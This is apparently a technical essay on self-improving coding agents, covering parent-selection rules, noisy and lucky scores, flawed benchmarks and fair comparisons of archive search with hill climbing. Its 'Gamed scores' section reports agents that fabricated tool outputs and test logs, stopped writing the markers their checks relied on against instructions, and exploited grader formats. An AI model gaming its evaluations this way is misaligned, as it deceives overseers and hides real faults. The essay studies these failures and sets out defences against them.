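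Some changes favored the leading program more and others favored it less, sometimes within a single run. On a problem about planning a cleaning route, the agent first used tournaments, in which it draws three programs at random and takes the best as the parent. It calculated that this picked the leading program only about 27% of the time and switched to a rule that raised the figure to about 58%. Six of the next eight attempts started from the leader, and all six made the program worse. So the agent made recently chosen programs less likely to be picked again. It multiplied a program's weight by 0.3 for each time it had been chosen in the last four picks, so a program picked four times in a row would keep less than 1% of its weight. Later, a program that combined ideas from two branches ended a 20-attempt stall.

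On a graphics-chip problem called LayerNorm, the agent instead narrowed its search. It had been giving extra weight to programs built differently from the leading program. When it found that only the leader's line was still improving, it dropped that bonus and multiplied the leader's weight by 2.5.

Another run exposed the weakness of counting only finished children. Six attempts started at the same time, before any of them had produced a recorded child, so a rule that favored the best untried parent kept picking the same one. Five of seven attempts went to that parent, and none of them improved it. The agent's new rule divided a program's merit by

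1 + 0.7 × (finished children + children in progress)

This closely resembles the second factor in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, except that it also includes unfinished work. It would be easy to add to any system that picks several parents at once.

The agent also found signs of potential other than the score. On a problem about stacking boxes, every large gain from a redesign had started from a program of about 27 kilobytes or less, while redesigns of longer programs had produced no gain and several heavy losses. The agent began reserving 30% to 55% of its picks for short programs. Short code is presumably easier to rewrite without breaking something, and neither a program's score nor its number of children reflects this potential.

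Judging programs by their descendants worked less well. On another graphics-chip problem, ConvDiv, the agent ranked each program by its own speed or that of its best child, whichever was higher. A program only 1.13 times as fast as the standard code therefore stayed ahead of one 2.85 times as fast, and the slower program's next children were the two worst results in the batch. The agent cut this measure's weight to 5%. The one fast child may have been luck, and even if it wasn't, the system could have branched from that child directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is less exposed to this mistake because it averages over the whole clade, so a slow parent lowers its own estimate.

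On ten contest problems, Organon's average score on hidden test cases was 20.5% higher than that of the next best system, EvoX, which also adapts its search strategy. But Ahmed and colleagues analyzed only one run per problem, and the agent made a median of 11 revisions per run, often to several parts of the search. They caution that progress after a revision doesn't show that the revision caused it. The selection rules are therefore best treated as ideas to test.

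Some of the later rules made the choice depend on whether the search was still improving. In the ConvDiv run, the agent concentrated on the leading lines and chose from the whole archive again only when the best score had not changed for ten picks. On a problem about enclosing territory, the agent at first reserved some picks for programs outside the top three. After the next breakthrough came from a child of the leader, it looked beyond the top three only when the leader had stalled.

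## Finding out why a score has stopped rising

A rule that widens the search when the best score stalls assumes that the system has reached a local optimum. That is only one of at least six possible causes, and branching from an older version won't fix most of the others.

| Cause | Sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True local optimum | Many different changes all lower the score | Test a varied batch of changes several times each | Branch from an older version or allow larger changes |
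| Lucky record | Later versions cluster a few points below one high score | Test the record holder again | Use the new result as the score to beat |
| Gamed score | A small change produces a sudden large gain | Read the change and run a held-out test | Remove the version and its descendants, then repair the test |
| Worn-out benchmark | Nearly all good versions fail the same tasks | Ask experts to read those tasks and their tests | Move to new tasks |
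| Proposer repeating itself | New versions barely differ | Compare their code | Change the prompt or start a fresh conversation |
| Limits of the frozen model | Better tools and prompts no longer help | Run the same program with another model | Replace the model |

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Comparing recent code changes takes almost no effort, and retesting the record holder takes no more than testing one new version. A local optimum should be the last diagnosis, because the evidence for it is that many changes failed to help, and that evidence is weak if the changes were all alike or the test was wrong.

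### Lucky records

Suppose a system has made 20 versions, each of which would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. It tests each one on 60 tasks drawn at random. The standard error of a score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the record will be about 52%, although all 20 versions are equally good.

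The proposer now makes a version that would solve 45% in the long run. Under the keep-best rule, its score has to beat 52%, which will happen only about one time in seven, so the system will probably discard a real improvement of five points. Anyone watching the scores would see one attempt after another fall short, just as at a local optimum.

These numbers apply when each version gets its own random tasks. Most systems reuse the same tasks, which reduces the noise because no version gets an easier set than another. Suppose every version solves 16 of the 60 tasks, no version solves another 28, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 16. The true score is still 40%, but only those last 16 tasks add noise, and the standard error falls to 3.3 points. The record among 20 equal versions is then about 46%. A version that always solves three more tasks, for a true score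 of 45%, beats that record about one time in three.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for comparing two versions on the same n tasks:

standard error of the difference = √((q − d²) / n)

Here q is the share of tasks that exactly one of the two versions solves, and d is the true difference between their scores. Tasks that both solve or both fail add no noise. With 60 tasks, a true difference of five points and q at 20%, the standard error is 5.7 points. If each version were tested on a different set of 60 tasks, it would be about 9 points.

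The drawback of reusing tasks is that the system ends up keeping changes that happen to suit those particular tasks. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting banking requests and solving math problems. Each loop kept a change if it raised the score. Loops that used 16 tasks ended with scores on those tasks 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking requests, loops with 16 tasks raised their own scores by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

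Hu and Tang use the term "lock-in" to describe how an inflated record score can keep later versions from being accepted. Their evidence for it is indirect. After a loop had accepted one change, the measured gains from the next accepted changes were less inflated than a fresh test would have led Hu and Tang to expect. Lock-in could explain this, since later versions would have to beat a score already raised by luck, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

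### Testing the record holder again

The simplest remedy is to test the record holder on another 60 random tasks. In the first example, its second score will be about 40% on average, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. If the system uses only this second score, the version with a true score of 45% beats it about seven times in ten instead of one in seven. Averaging the two scores would leave the record at about 46%, which still includes half the luck from the first test.

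Testing in stages automatically gives extra tests to the top agents, where lucky scores do the most damage. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, an agent went on to another 140 tasks if it scored above 40% on the first 60 and ranked in the archive's top two. If an agent with a true score of 40% got lucky and solved 31 of the first 60 tasks (52%), it would solve about 56 of the next 140, and its overall score would fall to about 43.5%. The system can make this correction without running all 200 tasks on every agent.

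Staged testing doesn't help a good agent that was unlucky in the first stage. A keep-best system would discard that agent, but an archive keeps it. A lucky record also does less harm in an archive, because new agents don't have to beat it to be kept. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, the lucky 52% agent gets about twice the weight of an equally good agent that scored 40% and has the same number of children, but other agents can still be selected.

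Ahmed and colleagues found that, on four of the 21 problems, Organon's agent had begun, without anyone telling it to, to rank programs by their average score over several official tests.

Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change can backfire. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, including a standard statistical test and a second test on separate tasks. None reliably beat the simple keep-best rule over a whole run. On question sorting with 16 tasks, using the statistical test lost 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with another, because it rejected too many good changes along with the bad ones.

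An occasional audit was a better way to measure a loop's real progress. Hu and Tang tested the first version and the current one on 64 tasks that the loop had never used to choose between versions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of two or three points. Confirming a gain that small would take a few hundred tasks.

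### Gamed scores

A gamed score can stop progress completely, because a version with a genuine score may never beat it. In a system that keeps only the best version, one with a false score of 95% would become the parent in every later round.

Zhang and colleagues found a case of this in a side experiment on invented tool use. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result as ordinary text instead of running the command. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the system, describes a fake log in which all the unit tests passed. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed real tests.

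Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this fault. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, based on whether it invented tool use and whether it used real tools. They detected invented tool use by checking for markers that the agent's program recorded whenever it used a tool. One agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it still had the fault. It had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect invented tool use.

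Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding them wasn't enough, however, because the test relied on markers from the agent's own program, which the agent could edit. A safer design would have recorded tool use from outside that program.

An archive can spread this kind of fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule skips agents with perfect scores, so an agent with a false score of 100% would not become a parent. But an agent with a false 95% gets about twice the selection weight of one with a correct 50% and the same number of children. Its children will usually inherit the false score, and each starts at full weight because the rule only reduces an agent's weight once it has children of its own.

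Suppose ten honest agents with scores of 50% form a single line of descent, and the last of them produces a gamed agent that scores 95%. That agent gets 28% of the picks. Once it has three children that also score 95%, the four together get 56%, although they make up less than a third of the archive.

This inheritance makes gaming worse in a self-improving system. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's trick passes to every descendant if it is built into the agent's design, and otherwise ends with that agent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that tries to stop this early. After a program passes the usual test, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Vesper never uses a flagged program as a parent.

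Gaming the score is common. In AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs to raise a score that the user defines. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, one user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." This happened even though a separate step checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started.

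An agent can also game a score without touching the test. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that improve an agent's prompts, skills or memory, and examined their largest gains on twelve benchmarks. They picked the one rule in the improved text that seemed most responsible and added only that rule to the original agent. This reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. Often the rule was just an instruction to write answers in the one format that the grader would accept. When they repaired the graders and retested the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

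The tricks can also be specific to the practice tasks. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports agents that had built guesses about those tasks into their own programs. One assumed every task involved the same kind of memory error in the same part of the code. Another version earned a perfect safety score that turned out to be false. Held-out tasks would expose such guesses, but they wouldn't expose a formatting trick if the same faulty grader scored them.

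Selection by score doesn't always make gaming worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured gaming on a kind of task that wasn't used in selection, writing fast code for graphics chips. The first agent gamed the test 55% of the time, a later agent in the same lineage 39%, and a still later one 32%. A version designed by people also gamed it 39% of the time. The experiment doesn't show which changes caused the decline, and 32% is still high enough to mislead a search.

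### Tracing and removing a fault

The archive's record of parents and code changes also helps an operator find the change that introduced a fault and undo it. According to Sakana AI, the researchers used this record to catch the missing markers.

An operator can find the first faulty version in a lineage of 16 with about four checks by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. If the middle version has the fault, the fault entered in the first half, and otherwise in the second. This works only if the fault stayed in the code once it appeared. If later edits removed it and brought it back, someone has to read the changes one by one. The tree viewer that Wang and colleagues built for AIDE helps with this. It draws a thicker line between parent and child when more lines of code changed, and it can compare the two programs directly.

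The operator should then remove the first faulty version and all its descendants from the list of possible parents. If only the top scorer were removed, one of its children would take its place, because they carry the same code. In the example above, removing four agents leaves all ten honest ones, and the search can continue from any of them. The operator should keep the removed agents' files, which may be needed as evidence.

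Removing the clade may discard real improvements in some descendants, but the operator can ask a clean ancestor to make those improvements again without the faulty code. Removing the clade also doesn't always remove the fault. In a system like the one by Weng and colleagues, where agents read each other's records, another lineage may have copied the trick. In a system that judges agents by their clades, the false results also raise the estimate for every ancestor, so the operator has to subtract them.

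Even a keep-best system, which never branches from old versions, allows rollback if someone saves a copy of each version. Those copies would be worth keeping even if branching never improved the final score.

None of this works unless the operator can trust the test. An agent that can edit its own test can make a faulty version look sound every time someone checks it. *Harmony Harness* prevents this by saving the evaluator, task definitions and tests before each round of editing, then restoring the saved copies before the next test. *Evo-Bench* (2026) keeps the scoring code on a separate host system. The agent can read earlier test results, but it can write only to its own workspace and the program it is improving. That program runs in a fresh workspace without access to the answers.

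Protecting the test stops an agent from rewriting it or reading the answers, but doesn't make it a perfect measure of ability. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but they note that an agent could still have gamed the training score.

### Worn-out benchmarks

A score can also level off because the benchmark has little left to measure. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks used for many results in this field, reached this point in 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why.

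The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task description didn't mention. One imported a function by a name that the solver would have had to guess.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
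- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. A self-improving agent near that level could run for months and barely raise its score, even if it was getting much better at writing software.

Some models could pass faulty tasks because they had seen the answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, which companies also use to train models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, it used its knowledge of a later release of the software to work out a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores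 on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found much less of this problem.

Memorized answers affect self-improvement runs differently from comparisons between models. If the model is frozen, every version of the agent has memorized the same answers, so memorization alone can't explain why one version beats another. But a prompt change could make the model more likely to recall an answer, which would raise the score without improving coding ability. Testing on recent or private tasks is the best check for this.

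Changing how a benchmark is run can also change the scores. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, it upgraded the test environments, the program around the models, and the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. A team that made similar changes during a self-improvement run could easily mistake the higher scores for progress by the agent.

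Faulty tests can also hide good versions. On one of Organon's graphics-chip problems, some programs scored zero only because they broke a rule about which code they could import. The agent measured their speed itself and kept them as possible parents for a while.

After moving to new tasks, the operator should retest some older versions as well as the current best version. Scores on the old and new tasks aren't comparable, and the current best version may have led only because it suited the old tasks.

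### The model, the proposer or a local optimum

If the scores are sound, the next possible cause to check is the frozen model, because no set of tools will make a model solve problems beyond its reasoning. Running the same program with another model tests this. Zhang and colleagues did so with the best agent from their SWE-bench run, which scored 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33.0% with o3-mini.

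Swapping the model in just one agent can be misleading, because a model's score depends on the program around it. In the agent that the run started from, o3-mini scored 23.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.0%. Someone who tested the two models only in that agent would have picked o3-mini, which did much worse than Claude in the finished agent. It is therefore worth retesting several stored versions after changing the model, since some may contain tools that the old model used badly and the new one can use well.

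The remaining possible cause is the proposer. If its recent changes aren't just near-copies, as AIDE's were, the operator can pause the loop, collect a batch of them and test each one many times. If none beats the current version, the system is probably at a local optimum. If some do, the proposer is working and the loop's normal test is failing to detect its best changes.

Zeng and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They had a language model write 100 "skills", pieces of written advice for an agent, and tested each skill 16 times on each of ten new tasks. The agent solved 49.2% of the tasks with the average skill and 57.5% with the best one. The best of 100 skills will look good partly by luck, so they compared the results with what 100 equally good skills would produce. When they chose the best skill for each task, a gain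 of about 3.3 points remained after this correction, so the model had found real improvements.

In a second batch of 100 skills, the usual tests did not reliably identify the better of two skills. Choosing by one test run of each was right 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip, and language models that read the full logs were no more accurate. In complete runs of two improvement systems, the systems' own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues retested the same versions eight times per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

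These results come from one benchmark and from written advice, which may have smaller effects than a new editing tool. Hu and Tang found a weaker proposer in their experiments, where only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction were improvements. A flat score could therefore come mainly from poor tests in one system and from poor proposals in another, and testing a batch of changes can show which is the cause.

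Sometimes a score stops rising because the search really has reached a local optimum. In one *Hyperagents* task, agents had to write a reward function, the formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The goal was to get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand for this kind of task often produced agents that trained their robots only to stand tall. Once a robot is standing at full height, small adjustments can't raise it much further. Jumping gets it higher, but the robot probably has to crouch first, which lowers its body. The agents from the *Hyperagents* system almost always trained their robots to jump.

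## What the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments show

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine improve a coding agent on two software benchmarks. They then changed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

### Eighty new agents per run

Each run lasted 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round. The agents used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their own code and to solve SWE-bench tasks. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, to solve Polyglot tasks, which made those runs faster. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

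The SWE-bench tasks all come from Python projects and may require changes to several files. Polyglot covers six programming languages, and an agent usually writes each solution from scratch in a single file. Because of the staged testing described earlier, only the strongest agents attempted all 200 SWE-bench tasks. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks.

The 200 tasks came from only three projects. The web framework Django supplied 153, the documentation tool Sphinx 25 and the astronomy library Astropy 22. An agent that stopped after the first 60 tasks had worked only on Django and Sphinx.

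### Scores, and how far they carry over

The first agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, and the best one solved 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from a very simple agent, so part of the rise came from adding tools that other coding agents already had. OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. In two weeks, without human programmers, the Darwin Gödel Machine had therefore caught up with a good human-designed agent but not surpassed it. On Polyglot, its best agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark for more than a year.

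The headline scores come from the same tasks that guided the search. The only check on a wider set was the full Polyglot benchmark, where the first agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not easier. More likely, the best agent was suited to those tasks or had been lucky on them. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the best agent's score on the other tasks was probably a little below 30.7%.

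The search could also have fit the benchmark too closely because the o1 model that suggested each change for SWE-bench was given the hidden tests for the failed task. The agent attempting the task was not, but o1 could have suggested changes that helped only with those tests. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no solutions written into the agents.

They also ran the first and best agents with other models:

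| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

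Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are not tied to one model. The SWE-bench results support this, since the new tools helped all three models. The Polyglot results are much weaker evidence, because the gain was 16.5 points with o3-mini but little more than one point with either Claude model. Most of that improvement seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

The Polyglot improvements carried over between programming languages. In a separate run that used only Python tasks, the best agent did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run that had used all the languages.

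### Six changes from the first agent to the best

Of the 41 working agents that the SWE-bench run produced, only six lie on the line from the first agent to the best one, counting the best itself. Zhang and colleagues list the code change behind each:

1. The agent checks its own answer and tries again if it has changed nothing or has edited only test files.
2. It can view a chosen range of lines in a file.
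3. It can replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part and carries on.
5. It writes up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a language model help choose the best.
6. Each new attempt sees the earlier ones and their test results, and the language model now only breaks ties.

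The text-replacement agent was number 24 in the run and scored 40.5%. The run had therefore achieved two-thirds of its total gain by round 24, and many of the later agents descended from this one. The last three changes added another 9.5 points. They also let the agent attempt each task three times, and some of the late gain may come from this extra computing, which the first agent did not have.

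Agent 6 had addressed the same editing problem by keeping the old overwrite command and adding several options for changing single lines or words. It scored only 23.3%, which shows how much a tool's details can matter even when its purpose stays the same. That was still above the first agent's 20.0%, so a keep-best system that found this version early might have kept it and continued to build on a clumsy editor. The archive avoided this because the better tool developed on another branch.

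In the lineage that led to the best agent, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

### Three simpler systems

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three others. The first followed the keep-latest rule. The second, the top-scorer system, always branched from the agent with the highest score. The third, the fixed-improver system, kept the archive and the usual rule for picking parents, but the original agent made the code changes to every agent.

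| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working children on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Keep-latest | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Top-scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| Fixed-improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

The keep-latest system barely improved on SWE-bench and ended at its starting score on Polyglot. One bad edit held it back because every later agent had to build on the damaged version. Only 26 of its 80 children could still edit code, compared with 41 in the full system.

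The 23.0%, often quoted as the score without an archive, is a poor measure of hill climbing, because a hill climber would have rejected the bad edits that dragged the keep-latest system down. Zhang and colleagues describe that system as the one without open-ended exploration, and their abstract compares the Darwin Gödel Machine with a system "without self-improvement or open-ended exploration". Someone who takes that last phrase to mean hill climbing will conclude that the archive added 27 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot.

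The top-scorer system is the most direct test of the keep-best rule. Zhang and colleagues designed it to reproduce, in their own setup, the approach of Robeyns and colleagues. It scored 10.3 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot. Hill climbing gained about two-thirds as much as the full system on each benchmark. Its final SWE-bench score was close to what the full system's winning lineage had reached by round 24.

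The fixed-improver system tests a different idea, that better coding agents are also better at changing agents. Its scores were 11 and 10 points below the full system's, and its gains tapered off early. A smaller share of its children worked, which also supports the idea, because the original agent, with its crude editing tool, broke more of the agents it changed. But the comparison covers only half of the improvement process, because even in the full system o1 chose what to change, and o1 never improved.

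An archive without self-improvement scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, and self-improvement without branching scored 39.7%. The two together reached 50.0%. The comparison doesn't include a fixed improver that always branches from the top scorer, which would be needed to tell whether the archive and self-improvement make each other more useful.

### How firm is the gap of about ten points?

The gap between the full and top-scorer systems is the main evidence here that an archive beats hill climbing, so it matters how much of that gap could be due to chance.

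The 8-point gap on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50. If exactly one of the two best agents solves the task in a quarter of cases, the standard error of the difference between them on the same tasks is about 7 points, nearly as large as the gap. With 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 3.5 points under the same assumption, which would make the SWE-bench gap of 10.3 points much harder to attribute to luck.

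It is unclear whether the top-scorer system's 39.7% comes from 200 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 200 gives that percentage. If one task returned no result, the score could be 79 out of 199. If the agent stopped after the 60-task stage and two tasks returned no result, it could be 23 out of 58. The standard error would then be about 7 points on SWE-bench as well. The figure could also be an average over several runs.

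Testing the final agents on more tasks would reduce this kind of error but would not show what happens when the whole search runs again. The system picks parents at random and the model's edits vary, so a second run might find text replacement at round 5 or never find it.

Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each score comes from the same 50 tasks, the only results that fit both numbers are 38%, 42% and 42%. The 38.0% in the comparison would then be the lowest of the three, and the average lead over the top-scorer system would be nearly 11 points instead of 8.

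That strengthens the case for the archive, though less than it may seem. If the two rules were equally good, and the top-scorer system varied as little from run to run as the full system, a difference of at least 11 points in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could also plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

Results may also vary more between runs with hill climbing than with archive search. In the three-feature example, a climb from a random start reached 35% only half the time, so a single run could not have shown how well the rule usually does. If the top-scorer system had one run per benchmark, its scores of 39.7% and 30.0% could be typical or could come from two unlucky climbs. The full system scored higher on both benchmarks, which makes bad luck less likely, but two comparisons can't rule it out.

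### What the extra money bought

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000. A run of the keep-latest or fixed-improver system cost about $10,000.

All three ran for 80 rounds, but the full system cost more, partly because it produced more working agents, each of which was tested further. At $350 for 60 tasks, testing 41 agents costs $14,350 and testing 26 costs $9,100, which accounts for nearly half of the difference in cost. Strong agents also attempted another 140 tasks, and better agents tended to cost more per task.

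The Darwin Gödel Machine paper answers the objection about cost by arguing that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that makes no progress, or that stalls and may never match it. The paper adds that language model prices are falling, that companies pay skilled engineers to design competing agents, and that many important methods were expensive at first.

This is a convincing answer for the keep-latest system. An operator could run it for twice as long for $22,000, but a system that gained three points in 80 rounds is unlikely to gain 30 in 160. The answer is also somewhat convincing for the fixed-improver system, whose progress had slowed. It is inconclusive for the top-scorer system, which does the hill climbing, because Zhang and colleagues do not report that system's cost. If it also cost $10,000, a fair test would compare one archive run with the better of two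 hill-climbing runs.

More runs would have been affordable on Polyglot, where testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5. At that rate, testing 80 agents would cost at most $400. Claude's work on the agents' code would add to that, but five or ten runs of each system should still have cost far less than one more run on SWE-bench.

### Did the search need the two dips?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the dips at rounds 4 and 56 show the benefit of the archive, because the system kept exploring from the agents from both rounds and later found one better than any before it. Sakana AI makes the stronger claim that some weaker ancestors, which hill climbing might have thrown away, "were instrumental" in later breakthroughs.

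A strict keep-best system could not have followed this exact path, because it would have rejected both agents. The lineage alone doesn't show whether such a system could have reached an equally good agent by another path.

The dips may not reflect real drops in ability. The standard error of a score on 60 tasks is 5 or 6 percentage points, so a child that is slightly better than its parent will often score lower. The parent may also have attempted 200 tasks and the child only 60. The last 140 tasks include some from Astropy but none from Sphinx, so two equally good agents could get different scores because they stopped at different stages.

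Any long lineage in an archive is also likely to contain dips. Suppose a new agent scores below its parent one time in three, through bad luck or a bad edit, and that this does not affect what its descendants achieve. A lineage of six changes would then contain two dips on average, and at least one 91% of the time. Two dips in the winning line are therefore not evidence that dips help.

If the six changes are listed in the order they happened, the dip at round 4 came from either the answer check or the line-range viewer, because text replacement came third, at round 24. If the answer check lowered the score, the search really did build on a worse version, because in the code the later changes that write several solutions directly reuse the check and its retry loop. If the line-range viewer lowered it, the system could have added text replacement to an agent without the viewer, because text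 replacement reads the whole file and never calls the line-range code.

By the same reasoning, the dip at round 56 came from either the conversation summaries or the step that writes several solutions. The sixth change produced the best agent, so it can't have caused a dip. That change extends the several-solutions step but would work without the summaries.

Even where one change builds on another, a language model could have written both in a single edit. Agents can also inherit changes that do little or nothing for the score. For example, one edit in the lineage of the best Polyglot agent mainly changed where the file tool inserts text, from just before the chosen line to just after it. The agent probably didn't need that edit.

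The top-scorer system is better evidence on this question than the dips are, because Zhang and colleagues changed the rule and observed the result. That result has two possible explanations. The full system may have won by going through worse agents to reach better ones. Or the top-scorer system may have lost because it kept branching from an agent whose high score was partly luck, while better agents sat unused in its archive. In the second case, reaching better agents may not have required going through worse ones, and retesting the leader might have closed much of the gap.

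A replay like the one with *E. coli* could separate these explanations. An experimenter would retest the agent that dipped at round 4 and its parent on all 200 tasks, then grow the same number of descendants from each. If only the dipped agent's descendants reached high scores, that agent was a stepping stone. If the parent's descendants did just as well, the later gains didn't depend on the dip. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and the models' logs, so other researchers could run this experiment. Testing 20 children of each agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $14,000 at the original prices.

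## Comparing an archive with simpler rules fairly

Replaying one weak agent could show whether that agent mattered, but to find out whether an archive beats a simpler rule, researchers have to compare whole searches that differ only in how they keep and choose versions.

### Four arms and their controls

Comparing four search methods (keep-latest, keep-best, keep-best with restarts, and an archive) is enough to separate the main explanations for a difference in results. The restart method divides its budget among several climbs, each starting from the first version.

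If keep-best beats keep-latest, selecting by score helps. If restarts beat a single long climb, the long climb was getting stuck or depended on luck. The archive must beat restarts to show that going back to versions from the middle of a run is worthwhile, because a restart already goes back to the first version. Some researchers add an arm that repeatedly changes the original version without building on any of the results. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this repeated sampling. Comparing climbing with this arm shows whether climbing helps at all.

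Each missing control allows a different mistake:

| Missing control | Wrong conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Same proposer | The archive gets the credit for a better model or prompt |
| Same starting version | The archive gets the credit for a head start |
| Equal money or evaluations | The archive gets the credit for extra spending |
| Several runs | One lucky run looks like a better rule |
| Held-out test | A rule that fits the practice tasks looks like one that builds better versions |
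| Keep-best arm | Beating a system that builds on its own bad edits looks like beating hill climbing |
| Restart arm | The benefit of several attempts looks like a benefit of old versions |

In a self-improving system, the proposer changes during the run, so "same proposer" means the same frozen model, first agent and instructions. It should also mean access to the same information. Many archive systems show the model several stored programs alongside the parent, which could help even if the system never branched from them. A hill climber can have this information too. In the keep-best system built by Robeyns and colleagues, the agent can search the records of all earlier agents.

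An experiment on mathematical proofs shows why the held-out test matters. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite its own method for writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 held-out problems. A high-scoring agent from generation 2 solved 38.9%, one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, and one from generation 15 solved 45.1%. The generation 9 agent had done well on the tasks that guided the search, but it was no better than the first agent on the held-out problems.

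A fair comparison also uses the same procedure to select each arm's final version. *SelfSearch* (2026) compares a new search method for self-editing coding agents with a keep-latest system and an archive system. The experimenters took the best-scoring of ten revisions from each of the other two systems, but took the new method's final revisions as they were. The paper acknowledges that the methods did not have equal budgets.

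### What equal budgets can change

Runs with the same number of rounds can cost different amounts, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs showed. Suppose a keep-best run costs $10,000 and is equally likely to stop at 40% or 50%, for an average of 45%. An archive run costs $20,000 and reaches 47%. Comparing one run of each would, on average, show the archive two points ahead.

But $20,000 also pays for two keep-best runs. Both stop at 40% only a quarter of the time, so the better of the two averages

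0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% = 47.5%

and the archive is now half a point behind.

The size of the budget matters as well. Suppose the archive has reached 42% when it has spent $10,000, and 52% when it has spent $40,000:

| Budget for each arm | Keep-best with restarts | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| $20,000 | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| $40,000 | 49.4% | 52.0% |

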